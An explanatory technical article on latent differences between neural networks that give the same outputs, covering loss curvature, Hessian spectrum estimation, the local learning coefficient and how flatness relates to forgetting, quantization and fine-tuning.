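# Measuring hidden differences between neural networks that behave the same

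## What it means for two networks to behave alike and still differ

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so two networks can give identical results on every test we run and still differ in other ways. One may learn a new task faster than the other, fail when an engineer compresses it, or compute its answers differently. These hidden differences matter whenever people substitute one network for another, such as when a developer tests a full-size model but releases a compressed copy, or when someone applies a safety evaluation of one version of a model to the next.

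### Weights, loss and training

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations over a given set of inputs are the network's representation at that layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. In a classifier or a language model, the last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a formula converts the logits into probabilities.

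Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, called targets. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each gradient step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks, and subtracts the result from the weights. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data.

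### Four grades of sameness

Two networks are behaviorally indistinguishable when their outputs match, within a stated tolerance, on a stated set of tests. The term means little unless both the tests and the tolerance are specified, and people use it for findings of very different strength.

The weakest form of behaving alike is an equal score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, described this in compressed language models. Accuracy barely changed, but some answers went from correct to incorrect and about as many went the other way. They called these changes flips. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public evaluations of compressed models and matched each with the original model's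 answers to the same questions. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy. Only 17 of those 145 had no flips, and in half of the 145, more than 7% of the questions had flipped. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 questions, 34 answers became incorrect and 34 became correct. The 7% figure is not an estimate for compression in general, because exact cancellation is more likely on small sets, as Singh notes, and the collection reflects what people chose to publish.

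Giving the same answers on a test set is a stronger result, but counting flips does not quite measure it, because two different wrong answers to the same question do not count as a flip. Two models can also agree on every answer but differ in confidence, as when one gives its top answer a probability of 51% and the other gives the same answer 99%. Agreement is also measured only on the inputs in the set. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify differences.

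Requiring a near-zero KL divergence compares the models' probabilities as well as their top answers. For two distributions p and q over the same answers, the divergence is the sum over all answers y of p(y) · log[p(y)/q(y)], and researchers average it over the test inputs. With two possible answers, if p comes from the 51% model and q from the 99% model, the divergence is about 1.57, which is far from zero. However, two models can have a near-zero divergence and still disagree on the top answer. If one gives the two answers probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and the other gives them 49.9% and 50.1%, the divergence is only 0.000008, but their top answers are opposite.

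A more serious gap comes from the factor p(y), which gives rare outputs almost no weight. If one model produces an output once in a million times and the other once in a billion, that thousandfold difference adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use this weakness to prove a theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* In the models they study, which include standard language models, the last hidden layer turns each input into a vector, each possible answer also has a vector, and the logit is the dot product of the two. They make a second model by shuffling which answer has which vector and moving the input vectors to match. They then lengthen the answer vectors in both models. As the answer vectors grow, both models become nearly certain of the same answers and the divergence between them tends to zero.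 The input vectors keep their directions and lengths as this happens, and no linear map carries one model's set onto the other's.

One remedy is to compare logits directly, since two networks can both give an answer a tiny probability and still differ greatly in its logit. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that if the logit distance between two networks is small, their last-layer representations are close to linearly related. KL divergence limits the logit distance only if no answer's probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the limit on the squared logit distance is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), τ is at most 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million, which makes the limit useless as a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues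 also trained image classifiers to imitate a teacher network. Students that matched its logits preserved the concepts readable from its last layer much better than students that matched its probabilities in KL divergence.

Exact equality on all inputs is the strictest sense in which two networks can behave alike. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they compute the same function over the entire input domain. Sampling inputs cannot establish this for a large network (how much a finite sample can establish is a statistical question), but algebra sometimes can. For the family of models in the 2025 theorem, if two networks are exactly equal and the vectors span the available dimensions, their last-layer representations must be the same up to an invertible linear map. The theorem does not constrain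 the earlier layers or determine the weights.

### Two kinds of latent difference

A latent difference between two networks is one that the chosen tests miss but that intervening on the networks or inspecting their internals reveals. Intervening means changing a network and measuring the effect. The change can be further training, noise added to the weights, compression, or replaced activations.

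Some pairs of networks respond differently to the same intervention. Others differ in their internal computation, meaning they extract different things from the input on the way to the same output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same. Correct labels evidently do very little to constrain how a hidden layer arranges its inputs. However, Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

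The two kinds of difference need not come together, and a very small network is enough to separate them.

### A network with two weights

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function. Suppose each has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output, b·relu(a·x), and that the weights (a, b) are (1, 1) in the first network and (10, 0.1) in the second. Both compute relu(x), because relu(10x) is ten times relu(x) and the factor 0.1 cancels the ten. Their outputs are equal on every input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them at any tolerance.

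If the training data consist of a single example, input 1 with target 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², both networks have zero loss. The curvature of the loss at a point (a, b) comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At zero loss, the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab. Its eigenvalues, 0 and a² + b², are the curvatures along two perpendicular directions. The curvature is zero in the direction where a grows and b shrinks so that their product stays constant. In the other direction, it is 2 for the balanced network and 100.01 for the lopsided one. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) analyzes the same kind of two-weight network for a general loss and finds that the two eigenvalues sum to a multiple of a² + b². Rescaling the weights can therefore raise the curvature by any amount without changing the function, which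 is the standard objection to reading much into curvature.

Next, the target changes to 2 and each network takes one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.005. Both outputs are 1 too low, so the step adds 0.005·b to a and 0.005·a to b. In the balanced network, both weights become 1.005 and the output rises to 1.01. In the lopsided network, a hardly changes, but b goes from 0.1 to 0.15 and the output rises to 1.50. The lopsided network learns faster here, but not at every learning rate. At 0.05, its output overshoots to 6.00 and its loss rises from 0.5 to 8.0, while the balanced network's output rises to 1.10.

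Random noise also affects the two networks differently. Adding an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight shifts the output by about 0.01 times the square root of a² + b², which is 0.014 for the balanced network and 0.10 for the lopsided one. Braun and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer networks without the ReLU. Apart from a constant, the expected loss under suitably scaled weight noise depends on the size of the hidden activations plus the size of the outgoing weights. With one neuron and an input of 1, this sum is again a² + b².

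Finally, the two networks respond differently to quantization, which compresses a network by storing its weights at lower precision. Rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25, a crude form of quantization, leaves the balanced network unchanged but rounds the lopsided network's 0.1 to zero, so its output is zero for every input.

| Reading | Balanced (1, 1) | Lopsided (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
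| Output for input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 2 | 100.01 |
| Output after one step toward target 2, learning rate 0.005 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| Typical output shift under weight noise of 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| Output after rounding weights to multiples of 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The readings do not all measure the same thing, although the lopsided network has looked more fragile on every one so far. Rounding and curvature, for example, rank the following two networks in opposite order. The weights (4, 0.25) also compute relu(x) and have a curvature of about 16, but rounding leaves them unchanged because both are already multiples of 0.25. The weights (0.8, 1.25) have a curvature of only 2.2, but rounding changes 0.8 to 0.75 and lowers the output to 0.94.

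Measurements of the pair as a whole conflict even more plainly. For inputs 1, 2 and 3, the hidden neuron's activations are 1, 2 and 3 in the balanced network and 10, 20 and 30 in the lopsided one. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score, does not depend on overall scale, so it gives this pair the maximum score of 1. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which Klabunde and colleagues list among the measures that do depend on scale, is about 34, compared with 0 for identical activations. The network halfway along the straight line between the two sets of weights has weights (5.5, 0.55) and an output of 3.03. Its loss on the original target of 1 is 2.05, although both endpoints have a loss of zero.

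These readings are all correct, but each leaves out something that another includes. A test of outputs depends only on the product ab, curvature on a² + b², the effect of rounding on where each weight falls between two grid points, and CKA on the pattern of activations after scale is removed.

The balanced and lopsided networks respond differently to interventions, but their internal computation is the same except for its units. Adding another hidden neuron to the balanced network, with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0, changes what the hidden layer contains. The new neuron is active whenever the input is positive but contributes nothing to the output. The enlarged network has a loss curvature of 102, and one step toward the target of 2 brings its output to 1.51, because the step moves the new neuron's outgoing weight away from zero. Both values are close to the lopsided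 network's. Rounding the weights still distinguishes the two networks, since it leaves 10 and 0 unchanged, and so does counting the active neurons.

### The same effects in larger networks

Some of these effects clearly persist in networks of practical size, not just in two-weight ones. Lebeurrier and colleagues rescaled the initial weights of image classifiers without changing the function they computed. On one standard set of small images, the rescaled network reached the usual accuracy in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. They chose the rescaling to help training, so this result is weak evidence of the effect rescaling typically has.

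*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) uses the symmetry to rescale the weights of neighbouring layers before quantization, which rounds them. Language models have a related symmetry, in which rotating the internal vectors leaves the outputs unchanged at full precision. *SpinQuant* (2024) reports 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, each followed by quantization to 4 bits. The best rotation beat the worst by 13 points in average accuracy.

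Different tests can also disagree about whether two networks differ. Braun and colleagues trained eight digit classifiers and altered each in several ways that preserved its outputs on the data. Rescaling neurons, adding idle neurons with outgoing weights of zero, and duplicating neurons all made test error rise faster under weight noise, though duplication had the smallest effect. None of the three made error rise faster under input noise. Another alteration changed only weights that respond to directions absent from the data, such as a pixel that is blank in every image. It harmed performance under input noise but not under weight noise. A researcher who ran only one of the two noise tests would have judged some of the altered networks unchanged.

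The main instruments for finding latent differences are these:

- Loss curvature describes the shape of the loss around the trained weights, either by its steepest direction (sharpness) or by how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss shrinks (the local learning coefficient).
- Loss curves under identical fine-tuning show whether two networks learn the same new data at the same pace.
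- Noise and compression sweeps damage the weights by increasing amounts and record how performance falls.
- Interpolation evaluates the networks on the straight line between two sets of weights and records the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the way.
- Representational similarity scores, CKA among them, compare how two networks arrange the same inputs at a given layer.
- Model diffing looks for the particular internal features that changed between two versions of a model and tries to say what they do.

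## Curvature of the loss around the trained weights

Curvature describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Researchers measure it partly to predict how much damage later changes to the weights will do. The measurements start from the Hessian, H, a P × P matrix for a network with P weights. Near a minimum the gradient is close to zero, so a small change Δ to the weights raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ.

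An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Moving a distance r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr². If λ is negative, the loss curves downward in that direction. Researchers usually plot the full set of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, as a density, which shows what share of the eigenvalues lies near each value. In trained networks, most eigenvalues are near zero and a few are far from it.

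The largest eigenvalue, or sharpness, also limits the learning rate. Suppose the weights lie a distance u from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes u to (1 − ηλ)u, which is further from the minimum if η exceeds 2/λ. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that sharpness at a constant learning rate usually falls at first, then climbs to about 2/η and hovers there, a state called the edge of stability. Different learning rates alone will therefore tend to give two networks different sharpness.

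Curvature also depends on the data, because the Hessian is computed from the loss on a particular dataset. A fair comparison of two networks' curvature therefore requires the same data and the same loss for both. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) derives the Hessian's eigenvalues for networks without ReLUs, assuming that the input features are uncorrelated and equally spread. Under these assumptions, a network that fits its data is sharper when one class makes up a larger share of the labels. On raw images, where the assumption about features fails, sharpness did not vary consistently with the label share.

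### Estimating the spectrum of a large network

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. However, software can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector v without writing the matrix out, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimate this Hessian-vector product from two gradients:

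1. Add εv to the weights, where v has length 1 and ε is a small number, and compute the gradient over the chosen data.
2. Subtract 2εv, which puts the weights on the other side of their trained values, and compute the gradient again over the same data.
3. Add εv to restore the weights.
4. Subtract the second gradient from the first and divide by 2ε.

Each graphics processor (GPU) shifts only the share of the weights it already holds, so the method works on models too large for one machine. It also needs no code for second derivatives, which Kalra and colleagues point out is typically missing from the fast attention routines in language models.

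If ε is large, the result averages the curvature along a stretch of weights, and the error grows as ε². If ε is tiny, the two gradients are nearly equal, so rounding errors dominate their difference, and the error grows as 1/ε. When the other factors are of similar size, the best ε is about the cube root of the number format's rounding precision. For 32-bit numbers, Granziol and Juarev put the best ε at 0.001 to 0.01, with a typical error of about 0.00001 in the product. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the best ε is near 0.1 and the error is about a thousand times larger.

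Their own tests did not quite match the formula. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, isolated large eigenvalues appeared only for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the estimated spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers. A badly chosen step can make two networks look alike by hiding the outliers of both. Anyone comparing two spectra should repeat the measurement over a range of steps and trust it only where the result barely changes from one step to the next.

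The Lanczos iteration uses repeated Hessian-vector products to estimate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian H. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1 and computes Hq₁. The dot product of q₁ and Hq₁ is the first coefficient, α₁. Subtracting α₁q₁ from Hq₁ leaves a vector perpendicular to q₁. Its length is the coefficient β₂, and dividing by β₂ gives the next vector, q₂. Every later step multiplies the newest vector by H, subtracts the parts that lie along the two latest vectors, and scales the remainder to length 1. After m steps, the α's form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, the β's fill the entries directly above and below the diagonal, and every other entry is zero. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of T, which are easy to compute, approximate those of H.

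Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends this to the whole spectrum. It gives each eigenvalue of T a share equal to the square of the first entry of its eigenvector. The shares add up to 1 and approximate how the starting vector divides among the eigenvectors of H. A single start can badly misrepresent the spectrum, so the method averages over several random starts, called probes. The lopsided two-weight network of the previous section, with weights (10, 0.1), has eigenvalues 0 and 100.01, so half of its spectrum lies at each. A probe along the first weight finds both eigenvalues in two steps but assigns a 99.99% share to 0. A probe along the second weight assigns a 99.99% share to 100.01. Averaging the two probes gives the correct share of one half for each eigenvalue.

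Rounding errors also cause the Lanczos vectors to stop being perpendicular to one another, and T then acquires false copies of eigenvalues that the iteration has already found. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones fixes this, but it requires keeping every vector in memory, and each is as large as the model. On Pythia-160M, storing the vectors in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit precision barely changed the spectrum, apart from slightly broader outliers at the largest usable step. Using 30 times as much data did not meaningfully change the spectrum either.

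The products take up almost all of the computing time. On a Qwen language model with 0.6 billion weights, Granziol and Juarev measured 12.4 seconds per product on one GPU and 2.2 seconds on eight, for a batch of 160 texts of 1,024 tokens. On a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, a product took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs and 5.2 seconds on sixteen. The rest of the Lanczos step added under 2% in the two cases they timed. A spectrum from 10 probes of 100 steps each needs 1,000 products, which would take about 2.6 hours at 9.4 seconds each.

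The largest model in the study was OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev believe theirs is the first spectral density estimate for a language model of that size. They used text sequences of only 64 tokens and 10 Lanczos steps, without the correction that keeps the vectors perpendicular. Ten steps give at most ten eigenvalue estimates per probe, which is enough to locate the extremes but too few to show much of the shape in between. The estimate includes very large negative eigenvalues, so on this text the model's weights are not at a minimum of the loss. Granziol and Juarev take this as a sign that the model has not memorized the text, but they call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. The demonstration makes it plausible to measure the extreme curvature of very large models, but whether the method could detect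 a subtle difference between two of them remains untested.

### Why the layers cannot be treated separately

A common approximation leaves out interactions between the weights of different layers by treating the Hessian as block-diagonal, with one block per layer and zeros elsewhere. Several methods for compressing models and speeding up training rely on this approximation or a stricter version of it. If it held, researchers could compare two networks one layer at a time.

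Granziol and Juarev multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector and compared each layer's part of the result with the part that came from that layer's own block. On Qwen-0.6B, with 28 blocks, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction. If the contributions from a layer's own block and from the rest of the Hessian are roughly independent, the layer's own block supplied about 10% of the result's squared length (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

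They repeated the test on a 1.3-billion-weight coding model that they had fine-tuned. The cosine similarity was 0.004 on average and the relative error was 1.21, with much better agreement in the final layer. This result calls for more caution than the first, because two products dominated by numerical noise would also have a cosine near zero and a relative error above 1. Computing the same product twice and comparing the results would distinguish real interaction between layers from noise.

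The shortcut can also cause errors in theoretical results. Singh and colleagues show that, for two-layer networks without ReLUs and with evenly spread inputs, the largest eigenvalue is the sum of the two layers' squared spectral norms. (A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input.) An earlier analysis gave the larger of the two squares instead, a mistake they attribute to a block-diagonal assumption. In the balanced two-weight network, the earlier formula would give a curvature of 1, when the true value is 2.

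### Critical sharpness

Even the Lanczos iteration may need hundreds of gradient computations to estimate the largest eigenvalue accurately. Kalra and colleagues study critical sharpness, a substitute that takes much less computation. It is 2 divided by the critical learning rate, which is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the optimizer's next update direction would raise the loss.

The search requires only forward passes, which compute the loss but no gradient. It starts from a guess and doubles the learning rate until a step increases the loss, or, if the guess already increases the loss, halves it until a step no longer does. This gives lower and upper limits on the critical learning rate. The search then repeatedly tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the critical value, until the limits are within about 6% of each other. With the previous measurement as the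 initial guess, the search usually takes five or six forward passes.

If the loss along the step is close to quadratic, critical sharpness for gradient descent is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the gradient's component along its eigenvector. Critical sharpness is therefore at most the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only if the gradient points along the sharpest direction. In small image classifiers trained on the whole dataset at once, the gap was large. The largest eigenvalue rose steadily from early in training, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the edge of stability. With small batches, the two rose together. In a small language model trained with a standard optimizer, critical sharpness followed the same trends as the corresponding eigenvalue but hovered below the stability limit.

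Critical sharpness can also exceed the largest eigenvalue when the loss is not quadratic over the length of the step. In the balanced two-weight network, changing the target from 1 to 2 makes the largest eigenvalue exactly 1. The loss then exceeds its starting value once the learning rate passes 0.73, rather than 2 as the quadratic rule predicts, so the critical sharpness is 2.7. For the lopsided network with the same new target, the two measures nearly agree, with a critical sharpness of 100.03 and a largest eigenvalue of 100.

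Because critical sharpness takes little compute to measure, Kalra and colleagues could track it in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with published checkpoints, through 4 trillion tokens of pretraining (the initial training on general text) and another 50 billion tokens of mid-training on selected material. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose throughout both stages. This rise was expected because the learning rate was falling for most of this time, which raised the stability limit.

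Critical sharpness is awkward for comparing two finished models because it depends on the optimizer, which determines the direction of the step. Two models' values are comparable only if the same rule produces both step directions, preferably on the same data. The measure is undefined at an exact minimum, where there is no step.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, raised the rescaling objection that the lopsided network illustrates. They were challenging the popular claim that flat minima generalize better, meaning they give better results on new data. Every flat minimum has a sharp counterpart that computes the same function, so sharpness alone cannot explain generalization.

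The usual reply is to adjust sharpness for the size of the weights. In Kwon and colleagues' (2021) version, adaptive sharpness, each weight can change in proportion to its magnitude instead of by a fixed amount. In the two-weight example, raising either weight by 1% raises the output by 1% in both networks. Measured this way, the curvature is 2 for both the balanced network and the lopsided one.

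This removes the rescaling problem, but not the one caused by the rotation symmetry of language models. A rotation changes the sizes of individual weights unevenly, so a proportional adjustment does not cancel it. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, likewise describe such repairs as limited. The adjustment can also discard too much. It gives 2 again for the balanced network with an idle neuron, because changing an outgoing weight of zero by any percentage leaves it at zero. The adjustment therefore leaves out the weight that made the enlarged network learn faster.

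Adjusted sharpness has been a poor predictor of generalization. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of it on image and language models. Adjusted sharpness correlated poorly with performance on new data and more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, the sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

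However, the search for latent differences involves more than generalization. The lopsided network responds differently to a gradient step and to weight noise, so its high raw sharpness is informative if the planned intervention acts on the raw weights. The objection is also weaker for two networks trained with the same recipe. Singh and colleagues cite earlier results that layers become more balanced under both weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and gradient descent at the edge of stability. An extreme mismatch in scale is therefore less likely to arise by accident.

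### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient avoids the rescaling problem by measuring how fast a volume shrinks instead of how steeply the loss rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings near a solution that have loss within ε of the solution's own loss. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ, sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting with half the remaining excess loss.

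Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works through two small cases. For the loss w² with a single weight, the settings with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. More generally, a bowl-shaped minimum with d weights has λ = d/2. The loss a²b² has two weights but is zero along both axes, so the region of low loss is a thin cross with an area of order √ε·log(1/ε). Its λ is still ½, compared with 1 for a bowl with two weights. A low λ means near-optimal settings remain plentiful even when the allowed loss is very small.

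The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. In this theory, each region of weights has a free energy of approximately nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss and λ is the coefficient. Regions with lower free energy get more probability, so if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient gets more probability once n is large enough. But gradient descent does not sample from a Bayesian distribution, and Levine calls it a central open question whether this geometry predicts which solution training finds.

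Smooth changes of coordinates, including rescaling, leave the coefficient unchanged. In the two-weight example, the solutions with zero loss form a curve, and the settings with a loss below ε form a strip around it. The strip is about seven times narrower at the lopsided network than at the balanced one, but halving ε narrows it by a factor of √2 at both places, so both networks have a coefficient of ½. Their outputs nevertheless moved by very different amounts in the same small gradient step. The strip's width reflects this difference, but the coefficient ignores the width. This invariance removes an artefact of how the weights are scaled, but it also discards information about training under a fixed optimizer, because ordinary gradient descent depends on that scale.

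### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by letting the weights wander randomly near the solution w* and recording how much the loss rises. Wang and Murfet give the standard estimator as

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where E[L(w)] is the average loss over the sampled weights. The sampler draws weights with a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly it avoids high loss, and the localization strength γ pulls it back toward w*. The sampler itself, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is gradient descent with random noise added at every step.

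If the loss is quadratic along a single direction with curvature h, the expected excess loss is h/[2(nβh + γ)], and the direction contributes ½·nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate. A steep direction contributes nearly ½ and a flat one contributes nothing, as the definition requires. A gently curved direction contributes an amount in between that depends on the settings γ and β.

The settings can bring back the dependence on scale that the coefficient was meant to remove. With nβ = 100 and γ = 100, the quadratic formula gives about 0.33 for the balanced two-weight network and 0.50 for the lopsided one, although both have a true coefficient of ½. The sampler's step size also distorts the estimates, because a step too long for a steep direction makes the weights overshoot. At a step size of 0.0001 in the standard algorithm, the estimates become 0.34 and 0.66. A fair comparison needs the same settings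 for both networks, and a difference is convincing only if it persists when those settings change.

### Solutions with equal loss and different coefficients

Cullen and colleagues used the coefficient to study grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later answers new examples correctly. They trained two-layer networks, which squared each neuron's input instead of applying a ReLU, to add numbers modulo 53. Training accuracy saturated almost immediately. During the long delay that followed, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on new examples climbed sharply. They averaged the curves over 100 random seeds and estimated the coefficient from training data alone. Checkpoints from before and after the transition have almost the same training accuracy but different coefficients.

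The study also tracked the Hessian's trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. Hutchinson's method estimates it by averaging v·Hv over vectors v with random entries of +1 and −1. The trace and the coefficient moved together until the network had learned to generalize. Afterwards, with accuracy at its maximum on both training and new data, the coefficient kept falling while the trace began to rise. A later checkpoint from this period would therefore be flatter than an earlier one according to the coefficient, but sharper according to the trace. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network was dropping unneeded directions while the loss became steeper along the remaining ones.

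The measured trajectory supports their account better than their formulas do. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formula for a memorizing solution gives a coefficient of at most about 27,000, and the generic formula for a generalizing solution gives about 81,000, which is the reverse of the order their account requires. The two values are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also note that the second formula overestimates the coefficient when the solution uses fewer distinct neurons. In their experiments, the final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, even though networks of every width generalized. A difference in the coefficient between two networks of different sizes may therefore reflect only their size.

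Wang and Murfet studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data excluded incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Independently trained networks learned one algorithm or the other, and the two give different answers only on the excluded strings.

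Wang and Murfet changed the data used to measure the coefficient by adding strings that were correctly nested except for extra closing brackets at the end. The coefficient rose substantially for networks that checked nesting and hardly at all for those that counted. Both algorithms classify the added strings correctly, so accuracy on them does not reveal the difference. When they trained 100 new networks on the modified data, all of them learned to count, and average accuracy on the excluded strings fell from 0.31 to 0.004.

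A second modification was meant to make counting more complex, but it lowered the coefficient for both kinds of network, especially those that checked nesting. Retraining still shifted networks toward nesting, as intended, but not because counting had become more complex. Average accuracy on the excluded strings rose to 0.50. Wang and Murfet suggest the coefficient may have changed in an unexpected way because their theory describes only very small changes in data. The coefficient separated the two algorithms in both cases, but predictions of how it will respond to a given change in the data are less reliable.

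### Does curvature predict the response to fine-tuning?

The quadratic approximation predicts forgetting, the rise in a model's pretraining loss after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss should rise by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, which is half the squared length of Δ times the curvature in the direction of Δ. That curvature cannot exceed the sharpness but can be far smaller, so sharpness alone gives only an upper bound on the predicted rise for a given length of Δ.

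Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether flatter models forget less and whether this approximation explains the effect. They pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, in more than 80 runs, then ran 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. They pretrained some models with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and others with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This steers training toward weights around which the loss stays low, but takes about twice the compute per step.

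Models trained with SAM generally forgot less. For models with 60 million weights and 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after AdamW and 0.1 after SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. Watts and colleagues also compared models with equal pretraining loss, to rule out the possibility that SAM helps only because it trains more slowly and so behaves like AdamW stopped early. The SAM models still forgot less. This is a latent difference, because models that score the same before fine-tuning then lose different amounts of what they learned in pretraining.

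Two simpler changes, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter period of lowering the learning rate at the end of training, also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. Lowering the learning rate over the last 5% of training gave the least forgetting, while 20% gave the best pretraining loss. Both changes and SAM also reduced the damage from weight noise and 4-bit quantization. At 24 billion tokens, for example, SAM cut the rise in loss after quantization from 0.14 to 0.08.

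To try SAM at a larger scale, Watts and colleagues applied it only during the 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo-2-1B. The SAM model scored 42.9 on a set of pretraining benchmarks, against 43.2 for the standard version. After fine-tuning, the SAM model had lost 31% less performance than the standard one on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction-following data. Under 4-bit quantization, it lost 40% less. The paper's results section counts a fourth dataset, of music-related text, among the improvements, but its conclusion says that forgetting did not improve there.

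The team tested the quadratic approximation directly only on the 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code. For each run, they predicted the loss from the Hessian and the actual change in the weights, then compared the prediction with the observed loss. The prediction was usually too high, so it served as a rough upper limit on forgetting. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small and became less accurate as the rate grew. It was also more accurate for SAM than for AdamW, and less accurate after longer pretraining.

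As the theory predicts, directional curvature was lower for SAM than for AdamW throughout, and it fell steadily as the peak pretraining learning rate rose. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss in the direction of fine-tuning, not by making the weights move less. That conclusion also requires that the weights moved about equally far in both kinds of model, which curvature values alone cannot show. They acknowledge that the direction of movement depends on the model, so the measured curvature describes a model together with its fine-tuning run.

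This limits what curvature can predict in advance, because nobody knows Δ until fine-tuning is finished. The relative version of critical sharpness needs only the first step. Kalra and colleagues define it by computing an update from the fine-tuning data and finding the smallest learning rate at which that update raises the loss on other data, such as the original pretraining text. On OLMo-2 7B, when the fine-tuning mixture was mostly mathematics, this measure was about ten times higher for pretraining text than for the other tasks. The curves for the different tasks crossed when pretraining text made up around 70% of the mixture, which suggested that this mixture would allow the largest learning rate without harming any of them.

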